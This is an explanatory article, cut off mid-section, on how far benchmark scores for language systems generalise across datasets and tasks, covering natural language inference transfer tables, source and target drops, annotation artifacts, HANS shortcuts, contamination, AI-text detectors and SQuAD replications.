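# Generalisation of language systems across datasets and tasks

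## What a benchmark score is taken to show

A benchmark for language systems is a fixed set of test items with known answers, together with a rule for scoring a system's outputs. Researchers use benchmarks to compare systems, and companies and governments treat the scores as evidence of what a system can do. How far this is justified depends on generalisation. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) roughly defines generalisation as the successful transfer of knowledge and strategies from past experience to new experience. (NLP, natural language processing, is the field that builds such systems.) A system can do well on one set of test items and badly on another set written for the same purpose, so a score alone is not enough to show that the system has a skill.

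### One task and one dataset

Natural language inference is the task of deciding how two sentences relate in meaning. The system receives a premise and a hypothesis and picks one of three labels: entailment if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if it could be either. For example, the premise "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails the hypothesis "Some men are playing a sport".

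The pair comes from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) built it from photo captions and described it in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. About 2,500 online workers read captions without seeing the photos. For each caption they wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the scene, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For roughly a tenth of the pairs, four more people chose a label, and any label with at least three of the five votes became the official one. The vote was unanimous for the soccer pair, but for only 58% of all the pairs checked this way, and for 2% no label won three votes. The "known answers" of a benchmark like this are therefore majority opinions and contain some noise.

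A task is a kind of problem, and a dataset is one collection of labelled examples of it, gathered in a particular way. SNLI has a training set of 550,152 pairs for the system to learn from, a development set of 10,000 pairs for adjusting the system, and a test set of 10,000 pairs for the final score. No caption appears in more than one set.

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of test items the system labels correctly. SNLI's three labels are almost equally common, so a system that always gives the most frequent one scores only about 34%. Accuracy misleads when one label is rare. If ten of 100 test pairs are contradictions, a system that never answers "contradiction" but gets everything else right scores 90%.

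Researchers therefore often also report F1, which combines precision and recall for one label. Precision is the share of the system's "contradiction" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the real contradictions that the system finds. F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If there are ten real contradictions, and the system labels eight pairs as contradictions and gets six of them right, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.60 and F1 is 0.67. A system that never uses the label gets an F1 of zero. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) scores one inference dataset with few neutral examples by accuracy and by the unweighted average of the F1 for each label. It scores some questions with short written answers using a version of F1 that counts the words an answer shares with the correct one.

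The meaning of a score also depends on how developers prepared the system for the task. Most current systems begin with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict words in a very large body of text. Developers can then fine-tune the network, adjusting its parameters by training it further on labelled examples of the task. They can also prompt it, which leaves the parameters unchanged and presents the task as text, with a premise, a hypothesis, and a question about whether one follows from the other. A zero-shot prompt contains only this text, while a few-shot prompt puts a few solved examples before it. The same score would mean something different for a model fine-tuned on half a million SNLI pairs than for a model prompted with four.

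### Four claims of increasing strength

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measurement to Meaning* that a claim needs stronger evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured. Claims based on a score from a dataset like SNLI range from how well a system would do on more sentence pairs of the same kind to how good its language ability is as a whole.

The weakest claim is that the system will do equally well on more examples from this collection. ESIM, a neural network designed for inference, scored 86.7% on SNLI's test set after training on SNLI's training set, which makes this an in-distribution test. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out when such a figure supports the claim. The error on a test set of n items is

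R̂ = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where f(xᵢ) is the system's label for pair xᵢ, yᵢ is the official label, and ℓ is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. Accuracy is 1 − R̂. This number estimates the expected error, the average over all the pairs that the same procedure could produce, on three conditions: the system is independent of the test items, the items are independent draws from a single distribution, and there are enough of them. The size condition is easy to check. With 10,000 independent items, an accuracy of 86.7% has a 95% margin of about 0.7 points either way; with 250 items the margin is about 4 points.

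Keeping a system independent of its test is harder, because researchers reuse public test sets for years and keep whatever changes raise the score. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a team that tried to measure the effect in image recognition by rebuilding the test set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using the original method. Models did about 11 to 14% worse on the copy. Newer models lost less, whereas over-tuning to the old test should have made them lose more, so the team attributed the drop to small differences in data collection that remained even though they had followed the original method.

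That result bears on the next, broader claim, that the system does well on other datasets for the same task. That claim needs a cross-dataset test, and preferably several. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, built a second large inference dataset, MultiNLI, by much the same writing procedure as SNLI. Its premises come from ten genres, including fiction, telephone calls and government documents, and only five of the ten appear in the training set. ESIM trained on MultiNLI scored 72.3% on the five familiar genres, 72.1% on the five new ones and 60.7% on SNLI. The SNLI score is 11.6 points below the same model's score on familiar genres and 26 points below the score of an ESIM trained on SNLI. Either figure can correctly be reported as the transfer gap, so a reader who sees only one needs to know the baseline.

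Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, adds a check across many models. If two independently built benchmarks measure the same task, the models' scores on them should correlate strongly. Such a correlation shows that the benchmarks rank the models similarly, but gives little information about how accurate each model is. In image recognition, rankings from ImageNet carry over to many other datasets even where accuracies drop sharply. A finding that model A beats model B can therefore hold on a new dataset even if model A no longer reaches its original accuracy of 87%.

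An even stronger claim is that the system does well on related tasks. Someone who wants to check summaries against their source articles might pick a system for its inference score, assuming that both tasks draw on the same ability. The evidence for this claim has to include scores on tasks kept out of training. It should also include a statement, made beforehand, of which tasks count as related, since otherwise any success can be counted as confirmation. Freiesleben recommends writing that statement before building any benchmark, as a "nomological network" that maps the ability, the tasks that make it up, and the other abilities with which it should or should not correlate. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of mathematics. Scores on several mathematics benchmarks should correlate with one another (convergent validity), but the pattern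 of correlations should also distinguish mathematical ability from other abilities (discriminant validity). Without discriminant validity, the correlation between mathematics scores may reflect only that better models do better at everything.

The broadest claim made from a benchmark score is that the system is good at language, or at reasoning, in general. Salaudeen and colleagues compare two conclusions from success on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. It is reasonable to infer that the system can also solve textbook linear algebra exercises, but a much larger leap to infer that it reasons like a human expert, because human reasoning also involves common sense and adaptability, which olympiad problems reveal little about. Supporting the general claim requires test items that represent the whole ability, and some critics doubt that such a set can exist. Freiesleben and Zezulka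 cite the argument that only a well-specified task can have a faithful benchmark, and that general language understanding, the target of the SuperGLUE suite, is not one. This objection weakens the claim that SuperGLUE measures a general ability, but the suite can still be used to record performance on the tasks in it.

Few users need the strongest claim, that a benchmark score shows language understanding. A firm that wants a system to sort its own contracts can test it on a sample of those contracts.

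### Construct validity and criterion validity

Two terms from psychological testing help separate these arguments. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. A construct is something like reasoning or reading comprehension, which nobody can measure directly. Criterion validity is the degree to which a test score predicts performance on an outside task that matters. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) apply this idea to commonsense benchmarks by asking whether a model that performs well on one also performs well on a downstream task that needs the same skill. They separate this from the internal quality of a dataset. Removing ambiguous items improves that quality but does not necessarily make the test a better predictor.

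A test can have criterion validity without construct validity, or the reverse. SNLI scores might predict success at checking summaries merely because large models do both well. The prediction would then hold, but it would be wrong to explain it by skill at inference. Conversely, a sound measure of inference might be useless for choosing a system to check summaries if the main difficulty is the length of the articles. Salaudeen and colleagues list criterion validity beside construct validity, while Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, treat it as one way of assessing construct validity.

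Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles presented evidence for construct validity, and the reviewers counted fairly weak evidence, such as authors suggesting that their design captured users' intentions better. About 35% compared their benchmark with others that test similar abilities. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results, so most had not shown that their results would hold even for more examples from the same collection.

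### How test data can differ from training data

Hupkes and colleagues offer a vocabulary for describing what a generalisation experiment tests. They classify experiments by motivation, the type of generalisation (across topics or languages, for instance), the kind of shift between training and test data, the source of that shift, and the stage of training at which it occurs. A shift is a difference between two data distributions. If x is the input and y the label, the joint distribution is p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x), where p(x) is how common each input is and p(y|x) is how likely each label is given that input. The kind of shift depends on which factor changes.

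| Shift | What differs | Example in natural language inference |
|---|---|---|
| None | Neither factor | A random split of SNLI |
| Covariate | p(x) only | Training on photo captions, testing on telephone calls under the same labelling rules |
| Label | p(y\|x) only | The same pairs under a different rule for "contradiction" |
| Full | Both factors | New genres and a new labelling rule together |
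| Assumed | Nobody has checked | Prompting a web-trained model with SNLI pairs |

Label shift can be mistaken for a lack of skill. Bowman and colleagues discuss the premise "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" with the hypothesis "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean". The pair is a contradiction if both sentences describe the same event, and neutral if they may describe different events. A system that learned one convention would lose points on a dataset that uses the other, however well it understood the sentences. A low cross-dataset score is therefore evidence against a system only after someone has compared the datasets' labelling rules.

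How much an experimenter controls a shift in the data depends on its source. Comparing two existing corpora gives little control because they differ in many ways at once. Splitting one corpus by sentence length isolates a single property, and generating data artificially gives the most control but makes the data somewhat less realistic. The shift can occur between pretraining and fine-tuning data, between fine-tuning and test data, or, when developers prompt a model without further training, between pretraining and test data.

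Hupkes and colleagues applied the scheme to 619 experiments in 449 papers; the journal version, *A taxonomy and review of generalization research in NLP* (2023), covers more than 700. The great majority of the 619 concerned covariate shift. The share of assumed shifts had grown over the preceding five years. The reviewers considered this a step in the wrong direction and attributed it mainly to ever larger training corpora.

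### From single datasets to combined indices

In the mid-2010s researchers usually reported results on single datasets such as SNLI. GLUE (2018) averaged scores across nine language-understanding tasks, and by July 2019 the best system had scored 88.4, above the estimated 87.1 for non-expert people. SuperGLUE (2019) had eight tasks, most of them new and chosen for difficulty. BIG-bench (2022) collected tasks from many contributors for models that developers prompt rather than fine-tune. In 2025 and 2026 evaluators merged results from many benchmarks into indices such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI. Each step widened the range of tasks behind the main score and made it harder to say which of the four claims that score supports.

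### What "unseen" means for a model trained on the web

When a system was trained only on SNLI, anyone could open the training file. MultiNLI was unseen because its pairs were not in that file. General models learn from huge crawls of the internet, and evaluators neither know nor control what was in them, as the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* points out. SNLI has been public since 2015, so those crawls may include it. They may also include the paper that introduced SNLI, which prints the soccer pair with its label.

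"Unseen" could now mean that the training data contained none of the test items, none of the dataset, no examples of the task, or no text of that genre. If the training data did contain test items, which is called contamination, the score may reflect memory. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* distinguishes contamination from the inclusion of task-relevant data in pretraining, which is legitimate but can still make one family of models look better than another. Researchers can be certain that inputs are new on a small scale, but not with a commercial model. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) did this by using a model trained from scratch on stories generated by GPT-4, which should contain essentially no spelling mistakes, and then adding typos to the test sentences.

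The difficulty affects even the weakest claim, which is about further examples from the same collection. When developers train a system only on the collection's own training set, a random split keeps the test items out of training. A prompted model comes with no such split, so evaluators must first argue that the test items are independent of the model's training data. Hupkes and colleagues suggest looking at how psychologists test generalisation in adults, whose earlier experience experimenters don't control either.

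## Testing a model on a second dataset for the same task

Researchers can collect the results of several cross-dataset tests in a train-by-test table, which has a row for each training set and a column for each test set. The diagonal contains the in-distribution scores, and the other cells show how well each trained model transfers.

### Filling in a train-by-test table

Researchers choose datasets whose makers claim to cover the same task, then make the labels match. Some inference datasets have only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so researchers count a three-label model's "neutral" and "contradiction" answers as non-entailment. In another dataset, JOCI, people rated how likely each hypothesis was on a scale from 1 to 5. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, treated 1 as contradiction, 5 as entailment and everything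 in between as neutral. Even when the labels match, the datasets' annotators may have followed different rules.

The next step is to train a separate copy of the model on each training set, with the same settings, and score every copy on every test set. The table should also include the score of a system that always gives the most common label, because that score varies a lot between datasets.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018, revised 2019), in *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*, ran such an experiment with six neural networks and three inference datasets: SNLI, MultiNLI and SICK (Sentences Involving Compositional Knowledge). SICK's sentences resemble SNLI's because they come from descriptions of photos and videos, but its makers generated the pairs with rules and had people label them afterwards. SICK has only 9,840 pairs, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis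 used it only for testing.

The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of two of the six networks, ESIM and BERT. Of these two, only BERT has language-model pretraining. The last row comes from Poliak and colleagues and from the work of Gururangan and colleagues described below.

| Network | Trained on | Tested on SNLI | Tested on MultiNLI | Tested on SICK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | SNLI | 88.0 | 59.2 | 54.3 |
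| ESIM | MultiNLI | 66.4 | 76.8 | 47.9 |
| BERT | SNLI | 90.4 | 75.5 | 56.9 |
| BERT | MultiNLI | 80.4 | 84.0 | 55.0 |
| Most common label | – | 34.3 | 35.4 | 56.9 |

Across all six networks, accuracy was on average 24.9 points lower on another dataset than on the training dataset's own test set, with drops ranging from 3.6 to 33.7 points. The average depends heavily on SICK, which was used in 18 of the 30 comparisons. The mean drop was 29.9 points on SICK and 17.2 points between SNLI and MultiNLI. BERT transferred much better than the other networks between SNLI and MultiNLI, but on SICK it lost about as much accuracy as they did.

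After training on SNLI, BERT scored 56.9% on SICK, no better than always choosing the most common label. ESIM trained on MultiNLI scored nine points lower. Training BERT on SNLI and MultiNLI together raised its SICK score only to 59.1%. BERT's answers on SICK may still have been informative, since a model can gain points on two labels and lose as many on the third. A count of the errors for each label would show whether they were.

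### Two baselines for the transfer gap

All of these drops use the score on the training dataset's own test as the baseline. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (2023) calls this the source drop, and recommends also reporting a target drop, which compares the transferred model with one trained on the new dataset. If A(i, j) is the accuracy of a model trained on dataset i and tested on dataset j, then

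source drop = A(i, i) − A(i, j)

target drop = A(j, j) − A(i, j).

The source drop measures how far the original score overstates performance on the new data. The target drop estimates how much accuracy the model loses because it was trained on a different dataset.

Whether transfer is measured by source drop or target drop can change which direction appears to work better. BERT trained on MultiNLI scores 84.0% on MultiNLI and 80.4% on SNLI, a source drop of 3.6 points. BERT trained on SNLI scores 90.4% on SNLI, so the target drop is 10.0 points. The SNLI-trained model scores 75.5% on MultiNLI, which gives a source drop of 14.9 points and a target drop of 8.5. Transfer therefore looks better from MultiNLI to SNLI by source drop, but from SNLI to MultiNLI by target drop. The same reversal occurs for all six networks.

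The source drop minus the target drop equals A(i, i) − A(j, j), the difference between the two in-distribution scores, which does not depend on transfer. For BERT, this difference is 6.4 points. Because SNLI is the easier dataset, a model trained on the other dataset and tested on SNLI has a smaller source drop than target drop, and the reverse holds for a model trained on SNLI. Summed over both directions, each measure gives 18.5 points, so the choice of baseline changes only how that total is split between the directions.

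This weakens Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's conclusion, one of several, that training on several genres helps. They base it on results being worse from SNLI to MultiNLI than in the other direction, but when measured by the target drop, the same results are evidence against it. The problem is common. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* covers more than 14,000 shifts between kinds of text, across seven tasks and 21 fine-tuned and few-shot models, and attributes many large source drops to a move to harder text.

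Calculating a target drop requires a model trained on the new dataset, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis did not have one for SICK. Poliak and colleagues list 84.6% as the best result on SICK at the time. Against that rough baseline, BERT trained on SNLI has a target drop of about 28 points, so the difficulty of SICK explains little of the loss. The target drop also has a weakness, because a model trained on the new dataset can learn that dataset's quirks and labelling habits, which raises the baseline without making the model better at inference.

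### Hypothesis-only baselines

A model may transfer badly because it learned annotation artifacts, which are patterns in the annotators' wording that reveal the label. A simple check is a hypothesis-only baseline, a classifier trained to predict the label from the hypothesis without the premise. Since the label is supposed to depend on both sentences, this classifier should do little better than always choosing the most common label.

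In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) tested a simple classifier that uses only words and pairs of adjacent words. It scored 67.0% on SNLI and 53.9% on the familiar genres of MultiNLI, in both cases far above the score from always guessing the most common label. Poliak and colleagues' neural classifier scored 69.0% on SNLI and beat the same baseline on six of ten inference datasets, but not on SICK.

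The artifacts come from the habits of the workers who wrote the hypotheses. To contradict a caption quickly, they often added a negative word such as "nobody" or wrote that someone was sleeping. For entailment, they replaced a specific word with a more general one, such as "dog" with "animal", and for neutral sentences they added a purpose or a cause. Some of these habits may come from the worked example in SNLI's instructions, which pairs a premise about two dogs running through a field with the entailed sentence "There are animals outdoors".

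Some of the cues are specific to one dataset. The five words most strongly associated with entailment were "outdoors", "least", "instrument", "outside" and "animal" in SNLI, but "some", "yes", "something", "sometimes" and "various" in MultiNLI. A model that relied on the SNLI words would get little help from them on MultiNLI. Artifacts could therefore cause a transfer gap even between datasets with the same labelling rules.

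A high hypothesis-only score shows that a dataset contains usable cues, but not that a model given both sentences relies on them. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test pairs into "easy" ones, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. ESIM scored 92.6% on the easy SNLI pairs and 71.3% on the hard ones, and 86.2% and 59.3% on MultiNLI. The difference suggests that ESIM relied heavily on the cues, although the easy pairs may also be easier for other reasons. ESIM clearly used more than these cues, or it would have failed on most of the hard pairs.

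### HANS

Cues can also lie in the relation between the two sentences, where a hypothesis-only classifier cannot find them. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models were using three shortcuts of this kind. To test this, they built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a dataset of 30,000 pairs generated from templates. In half of the pairs the premise entails the hypothesis, as the shortcut predicts, and in the other half it does not. The last column shows BERT's accuracy on the second half, after training on MultiNLI.

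| Shortcut | What it assumes | Example where it fails | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 16% |
| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 4% |
| Constituent | A premise entails any complete phrase or clause within it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 16% |

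The same BERT model scored 84% on MultiNLI and 95 to 99% on the HANS pairs where the shortcuts give the right answer. The separate scores on HANS show that it answered "entailment" almost every time. Its average over all of HANS was about 55%, which on its own would be hard to tell from the 50% expected from guessing. BERT was never right when a pair swapped subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

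HANS is hard for people too. Online workers averaged 76%, even after the researchers excluded the 105 of 200 participants who failed simple control questions. Three linguists averaged 97%. But the workers did about equally well on entailment (75%) and non-entailment (77%), so they did not share BERT's bias.

McCoy and colleagues attribute most of the failure to the training data. MultiNLI's training set has 2,158 pairs that fit the lexical overlap shortcut and only 261 that contradict it. When they added 30,000 pairs built like those in HANS, about 8% of the original training set's size, BERT got nearly everything in HANS right. BERT had learned more than the HANS templates, but not a fully general rule. On a separate set of comparative sentences, the extra training raised its accuracy on non-entailment from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

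The weakness persists in newer runs of the same model. *UNMASK* (2026), which presents a method for finding such shortcuts automatically, reports that a normally trained BERT scored 84.6% on MultiNLI and 9.5% on the non-entailment pairs for lexical overlap. The reported spread is 0.2 points for MultiNLI and 9.8 points for those pairs, so an in-distribution score is very weak evidence of how strongly a particular copy depends on the shortcut. A version trained to discount the shortcuts the method found reached 54.3% on the non-entailment pairs and lost less than a point on MultiNLI.

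### When the datasets define the labels differently

Label shift may also explain some of the lost accuracy. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found signs of it in a small random sample of errors on SICK. In one pair, the first sentence describes a child running over fallen leaves and the second a child lying on a gravel road covered with dead leaves. The correct label depends on whether both sentences describe the same scene. BERT trained on SNLI classified the pair as a contradiction, but its label in SICK is neutral. BERT trained on MultiNLI made the same error on a pair about men playing rugby and men idling. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis concluded that SICK uses a narrower definition of contradiction, closer to the logical one.

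SICK does not apply that notion consistently, though. *NeuralLog* (2021) notes that SICK labels "A man is folding a tortilla" and "A man is unfolding a tortilla" neutral, but labels playing and not playing a guitar a contradiction. In Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's sample, taking off a cloak and putting one on is also labelled a contradiction. No model could learn a single rule that fits all of these labels. According to *MonaLog* (2019), researchers rechecked 3,016 of the pairs and changed 409 labels. If that rate held for the whole dataset, a system that predicted every corrected label would score about 86% on the original labels.

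Other predictions in the sample would be wrong under either definition. BERT trained on SNLI labelled "There is no one typing" and "Someone is typing on a keyboard" as neutral, and BERT trained on MultiNLI predicted that a sentence about a blond child entailed one about a child with dark hair. The SICK results therefore reflect both differences in labelling and real failures, and a handful of examples is too few to show how much each contributes. Merging neutral and contradiction into one label would remove most of the disagreement about contradiction, and researchers could also relabel a sample of SICK by SNLI's rules.

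Different definitions are a less likely explanation for the gap between SNLI and MultiNLI. Williams and colleagues had worried that deciding whether two sentences describe the same event would cause trouble in abstract texts such as government documents, but MultiNLI's annotators agreed well across genres. Dataset makers can also settle the question in their instructions. *Compositional Evaluation on Japanese Textual Entailment and Similarity* (2022) describes a Japanese version of SICK whose annotators were told to assume that both sentences describe the same situation.

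### A recent case: detecting AI-written text

The same issues arise outside inference. For *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues trained detectors of AI-written text on two corpora from 2025 competitions, PAN and COLING. The human texts in PAN are largely fiction, while those in COLING come from sources such as Wikipedia, Reddit and scientific papers. The detectors use measurable features of a text, such as sentence length and variety of vocabulary. The results below are for a support vector classifier, a standard method for separating two classes. When trained and tested on the same corpus, it scored an F1 of 97.3 on PAN and 76.8 on COLING.

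| Trained on | Tested on | F1 | Source drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAN | COLING | 76.6 | 20.8 | 0.2 |
| COLING | PAN | 78.1 | −1.3 | 19.3 |

The detector trained on PAN fails badly when judged by source drop, while the one trained on COLING transfers perfectly. Pudasaini and colleagues suggest that COLING's greater variety may produce more robust detectors, or that COLING may be harder. The target drops fit the second explanation better for this classifier, because training on COLING gave it almost no advantage when tested on COLING.

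A target drop near zero does not make the PAN-trained detector a good one, because the two models being compared can both be poor. The error counts that Pudasaini and colleagues give for 10,000 COLING test texts imply that 6,280 were AI-written. A system that always answered "AI" would have a precision of 62.8% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of about 77, slightly higher than either classifier's score. Even the best COLING-trained detector, with an F1 of 80.3, wrongly flagged 2,753 of the 3,720 human texts (74%) as AI-written.

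Artifacts are a better explanation for these results than different definitions, because both corpora label texts by whether a person or a machine wrote them. Pudasaini and colleagues estimated that the variety of parts of speech contributed most to the predictions on PAN, while the number of paragraphs contributed most on COLING. Among the texts that the best COLING detector classified correctly, the median number of paragraphs was 1 for AI texts and 17 for human texts. Paragraph breaks are formatting, which can change with the source of a text regardless of who wrote it.

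### General models on the inference datasets

A prompted general model has no known training dataset for the task, so researchers can't measure how far its score drops between that dataset and a second one. They can still compare it with models trained on each dataset. Min, Yang and Wein (2025, *When Does Meaning Backfire?*) tested GPT-4o on natural language inference without giving it any examples. It scored 91% on MultiNLI and 82% on HANS, while BERT fine-tuned on MultiNLI scored 84% and 52%. GPT-4o's lead is much larger on HANS, which suggests that it depends far less on the shortcuts that HANS tests for.

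Another result from Min and colleagues shows why overall HANS scores need careful interpretation. When they added a diagram of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, GPT-4o's score rose to 87% on HANS but fell to 75% on MultiNLI. They found that the diagrams exaggerated small differences in wording and made the model answer "non-entailment" more often. This helps on HANS because models tend to answer "entailment" too often on that dataset.

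Smaller models give mixed results. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) reports 68.7% on MultiNLI for Llama 3.1 8B with examples in the prompt, and concludes that small prompted models still cannot compete with fine-tuned ones. But Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, got 88.8% from OLMo 3 7B without examples, so size alone does not explain the low score.

In one study, eight models run in 2026 scored from 67% to 89% on MultiNLI and from 51% to 78% on ANLI, a dataset whose makers asked people to write hypotheses that would fool strong models. RoBERTa, an older network fine-tuned on MultiNLI, scores 87.8% on MultiNLI, so the best of the newer models is only about one percentage point better.

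To see whether the models still used cues, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed all the nouns from both sentences, which leaves many pairs difficult or impossible for people to label. They then calculated the share of above-chance accuracy that each model kept:

R = 100 × (s_pert − c) / (s_clean − c),

where s_pert is the score without nouns, s_clean the normal score and c the score from guessing. The seven models that answered directly kept 36 to 70% on MultiNLI but only 14 to 29% on ANLI. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, kept 43% and 38%.

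The models might have done better on MultiNLI because they had seen its pairs before. To rule this out, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made new pairs from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. They had two other language models write hypotheses, some in MultiNLI's style and some without its best-known cues, and kept the pairs for which human volunteers agreed with the intended label. All eight models scored 98 to 100% on the MultiNLI-style pairs and 93 to 98% on those without the cues, so they don't need the cues to draw these inferences.

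The models also use the cues when they are available. When the researchers removed the nouns, every model kept more of its accuracy on the MultiNLI-style pairs (50 to 75%) than on the others (37 to 57%). When they instead kept only nouns and verbs, which removes cue words such as "not" and "never", the order reversed for all seven models tested this way. The two kinds of pairs also differ in other ways, such as length, but the reversal is hard to explain unless the models were using the cue words.

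The high scores on the new pairs deserve somewhat less weight because most pairs had only one human label and the screening removed doubtful cases. Muse Glimmer 30B scored 67% on MultiNLI and 99% on new pairs written following MultiNLI's instructions. Part of that 32-point difference must come from the screening and from how easy the new pairs are, so the difference does not measure the model's skill at inference.

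## Finding out why a score falls on new data

A low score on a second dataset can have several causes at once, apart from the annotation artifacts and mismatched labels discussed above. Developers may have tuned their systems to the first test set by using it repeatedly. The new text may come from a different kind of source. The new questions may be harder, or their official answers may contain more mistakes. Separating these causes takes several comparisons.

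| Possible cause | Comparison | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning to the old test set | A new test set made the same way from the same source | Scores fall, most of all for the latest systems |
| Different source text | Several test sets made the same way from different sources | The size of the fall depends on the source |
| Harder or noisier questions | People answer the old and the new questions | People's scores fall too |

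Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, made all three comparisons. They start by splitting the change in a model's error into three parts:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′).

L_S is the error on the old test set S, and L_D is the expected error on data produced the same way as S. L_S′ and L_D′ are the same quantities for the new test set. The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, which arises when developers choose models by their scores on S. The second is the distribution gap, caused by the change in data. The third is sampling error, which is small if the new test set is large and nobody has used it before. With one new test set, researchers can measure only the sum of the three, so Miller and colleagues built four new test sets.

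### Four new test sets for SQuAD

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), released in 2016, contains Wikipedia passages and questions whose answers are stretches of text from the passage. Its main score is a version of F1 based on the words that a system's answer shares with the reference answer. By 2020 teams had competed on its leaderboard for almost four years and had raised the best F1 by more than 40 points. This made SQuAD a good dataset for checking whether heavy reuse makes a test set less reliable.

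Miller and colleagues repeated SQuAD's collection process, partly with the original code. For the first set, they drew 48 unused articles from the same list of 10,000 Wikipedia articles, took the text as it stood around SQuAD's release and matched the passage lengths. For the other three, they used New York Times articles from 2015, Reddit posts from January 2016 and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. Online workers got the same instructions and interface as the original workers. For each paragraph, one worker wrote and answered up to five questions, and at least two others answered each question. Each set contains roughly 8,000 to 10,000 questions. The researchers then ran more than 100 models from the leaderboard, exactly as their developers had submitted them.

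The table shows the average drop in F1 from the original SQuAD. The last column gives the F1 points gained on the new set, across models, for each extra point on the original.

| New test set | Models' loss | People's loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.92 |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 |

The Wikipedia set tests for overfitting. The models' scores fell by only 1.5 points on average, and part of that drop may come from small differences in procedure, such as giving each worker at most five paragraphs instead of a whole article. The plot of new scores against old ones is also a straight line, whereas overfitting should have lowered the later models' scores more and made the line flatten at the top.

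A slope of 0.92 means that better models lost slightly more, which mild overfitting could also produce. Human scores make overfitting a less likely explanation. XLNet, the top model, fell from 95.1 to 92.3, and people fell from 95.1 to 92.4 without having tuned themselves to the old test. Slightly noisier questions would explain both drops. SQuAD's development set, whose answers are public, provides another check. Scores on it closely match scores on the hidden test set for all but three models, whose developers had trained them on the development set.

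Overfitting is largely ruled out, and all four new sets were made with the same procedure, so the new Wikipedia set is the best baseline for measuring the effect of the source text. Relative to that baseline, the average model scored about 2 points lower on the New York Times, 12.5 lower on Reddit and 16 lower on Amazon reviews.

### What people's scores add

The human scores in the table come from the researchers themselves. They practised on 500 training examples, checking their answers against the official ones, and then answered about 1,000 questions from each set. This makes them a demanding baseline, and they scored well above the online workers SQuAD's makers had used to estimate human performance.

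People scored 92.1 on the Amazon questions and 92.4 on the new Wikipedia set, so the two sets are about equally answerable. If the Amazon questions were ambiguous or had wrong official answers, careful readers would have lost points on them too. The models' extra loss of 16 points must therefore come from the models. The target drop serves a similar purpose but, unlike the human comparison, it requires a model trained on the new data.

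The human scores show that the questions can be answered, but not what the models lacked. People have read reviews and forum posts all their lives, so this text was not new to them in the way it may have been to a model trained on Wikipedia questions.

Miller and colleagues sorted questions into categories to find out why scores fell. In a hand-labelled sample, about a fifth of the Reddit and Amazon questions needed world knowledge to connect different words for the same thing, compared with 8% in SQuAD. To test whether such differences mattered, the researchers took a model's F1 for each category and recalculated its average using the new dataset's mix of categories. If the mix were the cause, the recalculated average would fall as much as the real score did. The mix of reasoning types explained almost none of the fall, and the mix of answer types explained only a small part, as did differences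 in sentence structure between question and passage. So the models did worse on Amazon even on questions that were similar to SQuAD's by these measures.

### Tuning to a test set on purpose

The SQuAD result agrees with the ImageNet replication described earlier. Both are indirect, since nobody knows how much each team tuned to the test. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, did the tuning themselves. Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose before training, such as the learning rate. On three small GLUE tasks, the researchers fine-tuned eight pretrained models with 30 random settings each, and repeated this 30 times with fresh splits of the data. Each time they picked the setting that did best on a separate validation set and the one that did best on the test set. The inflation is

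Δ = A(λ_test, test) − A(λ_val, test),

where A is accuracy and λ_test and λ_val are the two chosen settings.

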